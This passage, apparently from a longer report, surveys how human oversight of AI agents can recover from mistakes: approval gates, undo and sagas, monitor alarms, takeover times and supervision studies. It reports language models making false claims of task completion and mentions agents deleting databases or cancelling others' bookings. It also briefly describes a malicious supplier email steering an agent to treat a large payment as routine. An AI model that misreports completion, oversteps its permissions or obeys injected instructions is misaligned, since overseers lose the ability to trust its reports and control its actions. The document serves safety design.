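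In practice, the paper limits its predictions to what traffic rules allow, so its guarantee doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light. The 2026 review adds that a fail-safe manoeuvre can itself provoke a collision if other people don't follow the rules. For example, a car that brakes hard to avoid one vehicle might be hit by another following too closely.

The choice of manoeuvre also affects how often the car has to use it. If the planner prepares only gentle braking at 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it has to slow down earlier when it can't see far ahead. *Tackling Occlusions* predicts that cars will rarely need their fail-safe manoeuvres. *SafetyNet* (2021) tested a related design over more than 150 miles in San Francisco, and the fallback controlled the car for about 7.9 percent of the driving time. It also missed some of the main planner's failures, mostly because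 it didn't limit how close the car came to lane boundaries or fully allow for uncertainty about other road users.

A system's fallback action may also be unverified. The driving system *AutoAgent0* (2026) brakes if it can't find an admissible path, but this braking doesn't have to pass the check that other manoeuvres do. For a planner that runs out of time, *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) suggests using the latest safe result from the current calculation, a safe part of the previous plan, or a separate plan for stopping.

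*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each driving behaviour to supply a fail-safe path along with its preferred one. A purchasing system could likewise submit a checked order with C alongside each proposed order with A. The company would have this fallback only while C's offer remained open, and C could withdraw the offer unless the company had paid to reserve the parts.

### When conditions change after the check

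An approved action can become inadmissible before it runs. Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, studies this gap in systems that first check an action and then carry it out as a separate step. His example is an agent that may write to a shared file only if nobody has locked it and the storage limit leaves room:

1. The agent asks to write. The file is unlocked, so the check returns "allow".
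2. Another agent locks the file.
3. The system acts on the recorded "allow" and writes to the locked file.

The check gave the right answer for the conditions at step 1, so a more detailed policy would not help. A second check just before writing would not help either, because the lock could arrive after that check. The solution is to make the check and the write *atomic*, so that nothing else can happen between them. For example, the system could reserve the file, check the conditions, write, and then release the file.

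Fernandez proves that no system that checks and runs actions in separate steps can guarantee that every action is still admissible when it runs. The proof assumes that an outside event can make at least one permitted action inadmissible, and that such an event can happen between the check and the action. The result follows almost directly from these assumptions, since the proof generalizes the three steps above. If nothing else can act between the check and the action, the problem doesn't arise. If outside events occur at random, the system can give only a probability that the action is still admissible.

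The result is still a useful design test. Fernandez classifies several widely used permission systems, including Amazon's IAM, as failing it because they approve a request that another service then carries out. The only fully atomic system in his comparison is his own Agent Control Protocol. A database transaction would also qualify, but only if it included both the check and the action.

A company can't include a supplier's warehouse in its own database transaction, but it can ask the supplier to reserve the parts before the review, or send an order that takes effect only if the parts are still in stock. In the second case, the supplier's system has to check the stock and accept the order in one step.

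#### Approval by a supervisor

Fernandez also allows a system to *escalate* a request, which means holding it for a supervisor. The action runs only if the supervisor approves it, and conditions may have changed by then. He proves that escalation keeps the guarantee only if the approval is atomic too, meaning that the system checks admissibility again and carries out the action in the same step.

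Suppose the purchasing system asks at 16:10 to place a 10,400-euro order with B, and the manager sees 13,000 euros left in the budget. At 16:40, another department spends 5,000 euros from the same budget. If the manager approves at 16:50 and the system relies on the earlier figure, the order exceeds the budget by 2,400 euros. An atomic approval would fail, and the system could then show her the new balance.

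The risk grows with the time a person takes to answer. If relevant changes arrive at random, on average once every 100 minutes, the chance of at least one during a wait of t minutes is

> 1 − e^(−t/100)

This is about 1 percent after one minute and 45 percent after an hour. The delay can matter even without a human reviewer. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that a short delay can cause the same problem when an agent operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. For example, a page might change after the agent reads it, so its click lands on a different button.

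### Matching approval to risk

Requiring a person to approve every action would slow an agent down, and frequent requests can lead people to approve without reading. Designers can instead set different rules for different levels of risk. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) for deciding whether to authorize each tool use as it arises, instead of granting the agent broad permission at the start. The decision would depend on who delegated the task, what the agent is trying to do, the limits of its authority, and where the information behind the request came from. The system could then allow the action, refuse it or send it to a person.

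For the purchasing agent, the rules might look like this:

| Action | Rule | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Read delivery records | Allow and log | The agent continues |
| Place an order that A will cancel for free | Allow and notify the reviewer at once | The order stands |
| Place an order with a 3,000-euro cancellation fee | Require approval | The request goes to a deputy before the offer expires |
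| Notify the losing bidders | Require approval after the final choice of supplier | The notices wait |

The notices cost almost nothing to send, but they could lead B to sell its stock, so they need more protection than the order that A will cancel for free. Chen, Liu and colleagues similarly argue that a single click by a computer-use agent can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. The company therefore has to consider which options each action could remove, as well as its price.

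It also has to decide when a review is worth the cost. If p is the chance that an action is wrong, c the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L the loss she would prevent and k the cost of the review, including delay, then review pays when

> p × c × L > k

If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, a reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, and each review costs 6 euros, reviewing decisions before they take effect is worth the cost only when the preventable loss per error exceeds 375 euros. The preventable loss is smaller for an action that the company can reverse cheaply, so that action is less likely to need review beforehand.

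The rules fail if the agent can choose its own risk level. It might misjudge an action, or a malicious instruction in a supplier's email might cause it to classify a large payment as routine. Surapani and colleagues treat the main agent's proposals as needing checks, so a separate program should assign the level.

Several small actions can also add up to a large one. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found that limiting such combined effects remains one of the main unsolved problems. If orders below 5,000 euros need no approval, an agent could place three orders of 4,900 euros and exceed a 13,000-euro budget without triggering an approval request. A system that keeps a running total would catch the third order, provided it checks and updates the total in one step. Otherwise, two agents ordering at the same moment could each find enough money in the budget and together overspend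 it.

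## Undoing a decision after it takes effect

Holding an action for review takes time, and an offer like supplier B's can expire during the wait. A system can instead let the action run and undo it if it turns out to be wrong. How well this works depends on what the action changed, who has relied on the result, and how soon someone notices the mistake.

### Four classes of effect

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of AI agents that must change course partway through a task, calls an action reversible if a second action exactly cancels it. An action is compensable if no action exactly cancels it but compensation can still leave the world in an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or compensation would cost too much. Some effects build up over time, and an overseer can pause them.

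| Class | What the overseer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restore the earlier state exactly | Rename a file, then change the name back |
| Compensable | Offset the effect with a new action | Refund a payment but lose the card fee |
| Pausable | Stop the effect from growing | Halt a mailing after 2,000 of 10,000 messages |
| Irreversible | Nothing acceptable | Publish a trade secret |

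An action can belong to more than one class. The mailing as a whole is pausable, but each message already sent is irreversible.

The class can also change with time. If a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, a deletion is reversible until day 30, the recoverability horizon. The class can depend on permissions too, because an agent allowed to delete a file may not be allowed to restore it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore proposes that each software tool declare which action reverses it, who may carry out the reversal, what compensation costs, and how long the option lasts. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to tools, has labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but they don't directly give any of those four facts.

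### Undoing a command but not its consequences

Suppose an agent changes a price list and emails it to forty customers, and then a colleague notices that some of the prices are too low. The company can restore the old file in a second, but it can't recall the emails, and some customers may already have ordered. It can still send a correction or honour the lower prices.

An undo button that doesn't show this difference can mislead the person who presses it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system that operates several applications for a user. Before the system rolls anything back, it shows a preview that lists the steps it can restore and marks those it can't automatically compensate for. For the price list, the preview would show the file as restorable and the forty emails as permanent.

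Public descriptions of agents contain little about recovery. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources. Tool use was clearly visible in 40 of them, but recovery in only 2. Some of the systems may have recovery features that these sources don't describe.

### Snapshots and rollback

The simplest way to undo something is to save the old state first:

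1. Before the action, the system saves a copy of everything the action might change.
2. The action runs.
3. A person or program checks the result.
4. If the result is bad, the system puts the saved copy back.

Restoring a snapshot can only recover what the snapshot contains, and it can erase other people's work. Suppose a warehouse has 100 units in stock, and an agent reserves 10 by mistake, which leaves 90. A colleague then sells 5, which leaves 85. Restoring a snapshot taken before the reservation would set the stock to 100 and lose the record of the sale. A compensating action that adds the 10 units back gives the correct figure of 95. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, gives the risk of overwriting others' changes as a reason to write a specific compensating action.

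Another problem arises when the snapshot includes the agent's memory. Suppose the system saves the agent's state at 16:00, the agent pays a supplier at 16:05, and the program crashes a minute later. Once restored, it has no record of the payment, so it may pay again. If a manager had approved a single payment, that approval also looks unused to the restored agent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory over long periods, identifies both failures. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any way to roll back.

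One solution is to log payments and other irreversible effects outside the snapshot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prototype, ACRFence, that checks such a log whenever it restores an agent. The log helps only if someone has correctly identified which effects are irreversible.

### Sagas

A database can group several changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. A long transaction holds database resources and delays shorter ones. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting it into a *saga*, a series of short transactions that other work can run between. The database guarantees that either all the steps succeed or, if one fails, compensating transactions make up for the steps already completed.

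Each step T therefore needs a compensating step C. If the third step fails, the usual sequence is

> T₁, T₂, (T₃ fails), C₂, C₁

Suppose a travel system has to book a flight, a hotel and a rental car.

| Step | Action | Compensating step | Cost of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a flight for 400 euros | Cancel the flight | 80 euros |
| 2 | Book a hotel for 300 euros | Cancel the hotel | None |
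| 3 | Reserve a car | Cancel the car | None |

1. The system books the flight and stores the instruction for cancelling it.
2. It books the hotel and stores that cancellation too.
3. The rental company has no cars left, so the third step fails and leaves nothing to undo.
4. The system cancels the hotel and gets 300 euros back.
5. It cancels the flight and gets 320 euros back.

The traveller has no trip and has lost 80 euros. The airline still has a record of the booking, and someone else who found the flight full in the meantime may have taken the train.

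Cancelling everything may also be the wrong response, since the traveller could take a taxi from the airport. For a similar case, where a customer has booked flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel, Microsoft recommends offering another hotel and letting the customer decide whether to cancel. Compensation can remove alternatives just as the original action can. If the flight sells out after the system cancels it, the traveller can no longer take the trip and use a taxi, so the cancellation was a commitment point. The system could instead keep the flight and hotel and ask the traveller what to do, provided she answers before free cancellation of the hotel ends.

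The order of the steps affects the cost. If no car is available on one trip in ten, the sequence above costs an average of 8 euros per trip in cancellation fees. Reserving the car first avoids this loss, because the system detects the shortage before it books the flight. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the point of no return in a saga the *pivot*. Designers should put the steps they can compensate before the pivot. The system must be able to repeat the steps after it until they succeed.

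Compensation can fail too, for example because the airline's website is down. The system then has to try again, so each compensating command should be *idempotent*, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Otherwise, a second attempt might issue a second refund. If repeated attempts fail, the system in Microsoft's design alerts a person with the details of the failure.

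### Agents that act first and undo later

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to use undo as the main safeguard for AI agents. It argues that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the proposed code or command. The system runs the agent's action, shows the user what happened, and lets the user keep or reverse it.

GoEX offers two ways to undo a database change. In one, the database keeps the transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the change, which guarantees a clean reversal but slows the database and can make other users wait. In the other, the change takes effect immediately, and a language model writes a command to reverse it. GoEX tests that command on a small imitation of the database, but the command may still fail on the real one.

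Actions in outside services are harder to reverse. GoEX keeps a table that pairs actions with their reversals, and prompts the language model for a reversal if the table lacks one. After the first use, it records whether the reversal worked, so that the model is "wrong at most once". Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to those actions. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX limits which services the agent can reach. Patil and colleagues describe the design but don't measure how often its reversals succeed.

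#### Undo and retry in STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested undo in a system of AI agents that repairs faults in cloud services. STRATUS gives the service's condition a severity score, a weighted sum of its alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. It then follows a fixed rule:

1. Record the current state and its severity.
2. Carry out a repair plan of at most 20 commands.
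3. Keep the result if the service is running and the severity is no higher than before.
4. Otherwise, undo the commands in reverse order and try another plan, up to nine times.

In one example, a faulty repair raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS returns the service to a severity of 15. In another, the severity rises from 12 to 18 during the repair but ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the result. STRATUS also blocks commands that can't be undone or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

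Chen and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions on 13 simulated faults, using GPT-4o each time.

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts, without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first removed the effects of the failed attempt. The best rival system repaired 6 of the 13 but took about a quarter as long as STRATUS. On a second set of 18 faults, STRATUS repaired half and the rival repaired 9 percent. That result is less informative because, in eight of those problems, STRATUS relied on a restart to clear the simulated fault, and a restart wouldn't clear a lasting hardware defect or wrong setting.

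The rule limits only the severity at the end of each attempt. Customers who use the service while the severity is 30 still experience the failure, even if STRATUS reverses it minutes later. The score's three components also miss some problems, such as a wrong price in a customer's account. The guarantee assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the service at a time.

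### Choosing a saved state to resume from

An agent that fails partway through a long task often has several saved states. The newest contains the most work, but some of that work may be bad. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that is editing a document when one of its tools stops working. The agent has already saved an approved version and a later experimental version that failed a required check. Starting from scratch would repeat approved work, and resuming from the newest version would build on rejected work, so the best place to resume is the approved version, if the approval still applies.

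The system also needs a permitted next step. Zhang and Liu use "recoverability" for the ability to choose a suitable state and action together, or to stop if no combination is acceptable. The decision requires four kinds of evidence:

- **The failure:** what went wrong, and whether the failed action may have changed anything outside the system.
- **The checks:** which version each test or approval covered, and whether it is still valid.
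- **The saved states:** which of them the current evidence supports.
- **The next actions:** which are allowed from each of those states after this kind of failure.

For example, the approved document may be a good starting point, but the system shouldn't automatically rerun a failed tool that might have sent an invoice.

#### The experiments

In four scripted cases and 20 cases with documents written by a language model, the newest saved version was one that the rules excluded. A system that always restored the newest version chose wrongly in all 24 cases, while Zhang and Liu's system chose the approved version every time. The final document still passed its checks in every case under both systems, because later edits repaired the rejected version, so someone who looked only at the final result would have missed the mistake. In the 20 cases with model-written documents, the final check covered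 only a single protected item, such as a citation, and a rejected version could contain other errors.

A separate experiment measured the work saved by resuming. When the agent failed at the last of eight steps, starting again took 16 attempts in total, while resuming from the seventh step took 9. Restoring the newest version saved just as much, because in this experiment the newest version was also approved.

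The last experiment tested approvals that had gone stale, using six groups of three cases. In each group, the system was supposed to continue in one case, stop in another because the supporting evidence had expired, and stop in the third because an earlier outside action was unresolved. It decided correctly in all 36 runs, continuing in 12 and stopping in 24.

These perfect scores show that the software followed Zhang and Liu's rules, but not that anyone can write good rules for a real office, where people may disagree about whether an approval still holds. Zhang and Liu also tested document choice and approval expiry in separate programs, so no single system has shown both abilities.

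### When the agent doesn't know whether its action went through

Suppose the purchasing system orders from B at 16:50 and gets no reply. The order may never have arrived, B may have accepted it, or it may still be on its way. Even if the order isn't on B's order list now, it could appear a minute later. If the system orders again, the company may get two deliveries, but if it does nothing, B's offer may expire at 17:00 with no order placed.

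The safe response depends on what B's system guarantees.

| What B's system guarantees | Safe next step |
|---|---|
| It ignores a repeated order with the same reference number | Send the order again with that number |
| It lists every order within two minutes of sending | Wait two minutes, check the list, and reorder if the order is missing |
| Neither | Ask someone to phone B |

If the listing took up to fifteen minutes, waiting for certainty would lose the offer. A reference number can also expire, and B would then treat the repeated order as new.

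Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, built a system for such cases. It lists every situation consistent with what it has observed and blocks any action that would cause a new violation in at least one of them. It therefore blocks a risky second order whether the chance that the first went through is 1 percent or 50 percent. A planner looks several steps ahead to choose among the remaining actions, which can include checking, waiting, retrying, compensating, continuing with other work or handing the task to a person.

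This planner was compared with three simpler methods on 37 simulated cases. Two used fixed rules, such as checking and waiting before trying again, and the third looked only one step ahead. Each of the four safely completed 28 cases, with enough evidence available to prove it. Stopping immediately achieved this in only 2. The planner's fees were slightly lower than those of the main set of rules, at 188 units compared with 192, but it took 9.5 seconds to choose its actions, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules.

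#### Help for language models

The second experiment used two small language models on 29 of the same cases. Both models received the same evidence, and the same filter blocked unsafe actions. In half of the runs, the model also received the planner's recommended next action.

| Result | Evidence only | Evidence and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Safely completed, with proof | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
| Unsafe proposals blocked | 317 | 123 |
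| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |
| Handed to a person | 0 | 4 |

The advice clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show that the models needed a planner. The fixed rules completed 28 of the 37 original cases, so they completed at least 20 of these 29. Each language model completed only 15 with advice, although it was limited to eight proposals per case. An organisation with well-documented services might therefore do better to let a simple program handle unanswered requests.

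All these methods had more information than a real system would. The simulation supplied a complete list of possible outcomes, including the results of future attempts. If the list leaves out what actually happens, the filter can allow a harmful action.

#### Handing over to a person

In the 37-case comparison, the planner handed six cases to a person and left three others unresolved. These nine included cases where the system couldn't check the outcome, cases where the effect would arrive after the deadline, and one where the budget was too small. In one of the cases the system couldn't check, the action had succeeded, but the system didn't report success because it had no evidence of it.

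Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handover include the requests already sent, their known effects, the remaining possibilities, the unfinished work and the permitted next steps. The purchasing reviewer would then know to ask B about the first order before placing another. The simulation recorded the decision to hand over but didn't test whether a person could resolve the case or would respond in time.

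### Other people, repeated recovery and carelessness

Compensation usually concerns the parties to the original transaction, but other people may have acted on that transaction. A warehouse might hire extra staff because of an order that the buyer cancels the next day. Microsoft suggests marking the record of such an order as provisional until the whole saga succeeds, so that other programs can allow for changes. People outside the company may never see that mark. Shi and DiFranzo note that an agent can cancel another passenger's travel, and that this passenger may have no notice of the cancellation and no way to have it corrected. Only 1 of their 63 sources clearly described a way to challenge an agent's action.

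Recovery can also repeat without making progress. If the travel system keeps rebooking the flight and then cancelling it because no car is available, five rounds cost 400 euros in fees. Designers therefore limit attempts, to nine retries in STRATUS and three recoveries in Zhang and Liu's scripted tests. The counter has to be stored outside the saved state, or each restoration resets it to its earlier value and the limit is never reached.

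Undo may also make people less careful. Suppose 2 percent of an agent's actions are wrong and each error costs 1,000 euros, for an average loss of 20 euros per action. If undo fully repairs three quarters of the errors, the loss falls to 5 euros. But if people rely on undo instead of checking the agent's instructions, and the error rate rises to 8 percent, the loss returns to 20 euros. The experiments with STRATUS and the two recovery systems didn't measure whether people or agents take more risks when they can undo an action. A company could find out by comparing error rates before and after it introduces undo, including the errors that people reverse.

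## Whether a person can step in before recovery is lost

Approval gates, timed vetoes and undo all depend on a person acting in time. She has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and her action then needs time to take effect. She can recover an alternative only if

> notice + understand + decide + act + take effect ≤ time from the first usable sign of trouble to the deadline

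The action can take effect after the recoverability horizon, but noticing, understanding, deciding and acting all have to fit inside the intervention window.

### Two minutes too late

Suppose the purchasing system notifies the reviewer at 16:00 that it has ordered from A. B's deadline is 17:00 and the credit check takes 20 minutes, so the horizon is 16:40 and the intervention window lasts 40 minutes.

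| Step | Minutes | Finished at |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the message | 25 | 16:25 |
| Understand the problem by finding A's late deliveries | 8 | 16:33 |
| Decide to switch to B | 3 | 16:36 |
| Act by cancelling A and ordering from B | 6 | 16:42 |
| Take effect, after the credit check | 20 | 17:02 |

B's offer closes two minutes before the check ends. An audible alert would help the reviewer notice sooner, and showing A's delivery record beside the order would help her understand it sooner. The company could also run the credit check on all three suppliers in advance, which would move the horizon to 17:00.

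Average times can understate the risk. If the reviewer reads her messages every 30 minutes, a new message waits 15 minutes on average. After a wait of that length, she would finish acting at 16:32, eight minutes before the horizon. But she would miss the horizon if the message waited more than 23 minutes, which happens about 23 percent of the time.

### Measuring the horizon in robots

The clearest measurements of a recoverability horizon come from *RESCUE*, the robot study from October 2026. It tested two AI models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. The models worked in a simulator, on tasks that involved grasping and moving objects, with a limit of 220 steps per attempt. A simulator allows researchers to return to any earlier moment and try something else:

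1. The robot attempts a task, and the simulator saves its complete state every 8 or 10 steps.
2. The researchers restore a saved state and start an intervention from there. They do this at least four times, usually with small random changes to the arm's movements.
3. They estimate the intervention's chance of success within the steps that remain. The estimate is deliberately low, so two successes in four tries don't count as a 50 percent chance.
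4. If the result is close to the required chance, they increase the number of tries to 16.
5. They repeat this for the other saved states and interventions.

If τ is the required chance of success, the horizon H is

> H = latest t such that the highest chance of success from t ≥ τ

The main analysis uses a τ of 0.5. The study covered 1,562 attempts, 262 of which failed, and included 128,340 restarts of the robot from saved states.

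In one condition, a model called OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 of 481 altered versions of the standard tasks. The researchers intervened either by letting the model continue from the saved state or by running a fixed recovery script before it continued. The script made the arm pause, release the object in some cases, and move back.

| Interventions allowed | Failures with a recoverable moment | Median horizon |
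|---|---|---|
| Continue | 14 of 66 | Step 44 |
| Recovery script | 33 of 66 | Step 64 |
| Either | 34 of 66 | Step 64 |

Adding the script more than doubled the number of recoverable failures, although the robot and its situation were the same. Neither intervention could have recovered the other 32 failures at any point.

The horizon often passed before anything looked wrong. In cases where the robot only continued and dropped an object, the horizon came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so a person who waited for the drop would usually have been too late.

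The script made recovery less likely in some other conditions. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, 50 of 51 failures had a recoverable moment if the robot continued, but only 43 did if it used the script. With more noise, 51 of 87 failures had a recoverable moment if the robot continued, and 41 did if it used the script. The script's 20 to 30 steps count toward the same time limit, which may be part of the reason.

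Acting earlier didn't always help either. The researchers examined 20 failures more closely, with 32 tries at every saved state. In 8 of those failures, the script's chance of success fell and then rose again. The horizon therefore marks the last good opportunity, but the robot may not have been recoverable at every moment before it.

#### Late alarms

*RESCUE* also tested monitors, programs that raise an alarm when an attempt seems likely to fail. When the only intervention was to continue, every monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. One monitor counts the steps since the arm last moved noticeably. In the condition above, it raised its alarm at step 133 on average, long after the median horizons of 44 and 64.

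Alarms at random moments also came too late in about 73 percent of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures. A high share of late alarms therefore doesn't prove that a monitor is worse than chance. Recovery was often lost so early that even a reasonable monitor had little time to raise an alarm.

#### How many false alarms a monitor can afford

An alarm can also trigger a full stop, after which someone resets the robot and it starts again. Stopping saves time if the attempt was going to fail, but wastes a reset and a new attempt if it was going to succeed. *RESCUE* assigns a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to the time a typical successful attempt takes. About 13.7 percent of attempts failed in the condition above, so 1,000 attempts would include about 137 failures and 863 successes.

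- **Savings:** a perfect detector that stopped every failure immediately would save 0.227 per failure, or about 31 in total. The robot needs a reset after a failure anyway, so the detector saves only time.
- **Losses:** each false alarm costs about 1.24.
- **Break-even:** the savings cover 25 false alarms, which is 2.9 percent of the successful attempts.

An otherwise perfect detector was better than never intervening only if its false-alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2.0 to 3.3 percent, depending on the model and when the false alarms occurred. The step-counting monitor caught 88 percent of failures, but so late that its limit was only 1.0 percent. Its actual false-alarm rate was 7.25 percent, so never intervening was better.

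In the two main conditions, no monitor clearly did better than never intervening. Using the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13 but didn't change this conclusion. One monitor reduced costs slightly in a weakened condition where 34 percent of attempts failed, because there were more failures for it to stop.

These limits are low partly because the calculation counts no damage from failures. All 262 failures were attempts that ran out of time. If each had also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and a perfect detector prevented that damage, the same calculation would allow a false-alarm rate of about 14 percent. A company that wants to prevent damaging mistakes can therefore accept many more false alarms than these limits allow.

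The interventions were scripted and began immediately, and no human took part. A person would need time to respond, so the alarm would have to come earlier. But a person might have better options than the script, such as picking up a dropped block by hand.

### How quickly drivers take over

Research on automated driving provides much of the evidence on how fast people can step in. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all run in driving simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. The car drove itself until it signaled the driver to take over or a hazard appeared, and researchers measured how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button.

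The average time was 2.72 seconds, in which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 54 metres. The averages for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers had little reason to hurry. Several factors made a clear difference when researchers compared them within the same study:

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
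|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having closed eyes beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Hearing a request instead of only seeing it | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes and audible requests each come from five or fewer studies. Reviews differ on how much a request to take over helps. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster with a request than without one. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates requests with takeover times that are 64.7 percent shorter.

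These measurements end with the driver's first action, which may come before the driver fully understands the situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and recommend adding a buffer to the expected takeover time. In the studies they compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the suggested time budgets left a further 6.00 seconds on average. Liang and colleagues warn against designing for the average driver, because a substantial minority take much longer. They also warn against requesting a takeover too early, because a driver who sees no hazard may treat the request as a false alarm and ignore it.

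Real cars sometimes give drivers far too little time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars, in situations they couldn't handle, issued a takeover request only about half a second before drifting out of their lanes. A driver who relied on the request would have had to respond about five times faster than average to stay in the lane.

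### Noticing that something is wrong

A takeover request alerts the driver to a problem, but the purchasing reviewer has to discover A's late deliveries for herself. People often miss such problems because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence and to overlook problems the automation doesn't report. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated both effects in 1999 with a simulated flight task. People who had a usually reliable automated aid missed more of the events it failed to report than people who had no aid. They also followed wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

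Repeated requests for approval can make people less attentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

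Anthropic published these results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user. Lower stakes don't easily explain why they refused less often later in a session, since the stakes stayed the same throughout. But the testers who got through many requests may have been hasty from the start.

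When reviewers catch fewer errors, the preventable loss per error must be larger for review to be worth its cost. In the earlier example, a reviewer who caught 80 percent of errors was worth the cost if that loss exceeded 375 euros. For a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent, it must exceed about 2,200 euros.

#### Oversight of government algorithms

Governments often require a person to review an algorithm's recommendation, for example when a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents on such oversight and compared their requirements with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that the vast majority of this research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies require.

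Green argues that these policies can therefore do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem acceptable because a person checks it, and by letting agencies and vendors blame that person when something goes wrong. He is mainly concerned with reviewers' judgement rather than their speed, so giving them more time wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

He proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. A company could collect similar evidence by occasionally inserting orders it knows are bad and recording how often the reviewer stops them before the horizon. It would have to keep any missed test order from reaching a supplier.

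### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers how people supervised software agents in millions of real interactions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next.

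Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, which Anthropic interprets as a change from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. They may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

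Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person seemed to be involved in 73 percent of all the actions, but this is an upper limit because the classifying model sometimes misclassified actions as having human involvement. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones.

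At a rate of 0.8 percent, a task with 200 actions would include an average of 1.6 irreversible ones. The rate also leaves out options that disappear without the agent acting, as B's offer did.

#### Most corrections come afterwards

Later data suggest that users more often correct an agent after it finishes than while it works. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns and objected to the result or asked for a correction after 45.7 percent.

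Half of the agent turns took less than about 20 seconds, and 90 percent took less than a minute and a half. A user who looks away briefly may find that the agent has already finished, and recovery then depends on whether the user can undo the work. But one turn in a thousand lasted at least 55 minutes, long enough for a user to stop watching.

An agent that asks when it is unsure can reduce the need to watch it. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In *SWE-chat*, it asked in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The studies cover different users and periods, but a designer shouldn't assume that an agent will ask before it removes an option.

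#### Reviewing code is not the same as reviewing actions

Developers may check an agent's code carefully but pay little attention to the actions it takes while working. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference was not significant.

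An agent's actions can do damage that never appears in the code it writes. It might delete a database while producing a good program, and a developer who reviews the program afterwards would be too late to prevent the loss. Only 20 percent of the developers logged or audited the agent's actions, so many might also struggle to find out what had happened.

About 57 percent of the developers surveyed said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent) or chosen a poor approach (54 percent). Only 34 percent said they had intervened because it was about to run a risky command. Among developers who knew of at least one security incident or worrying practice, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The survey relied on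 volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, so it can't explain this difference.

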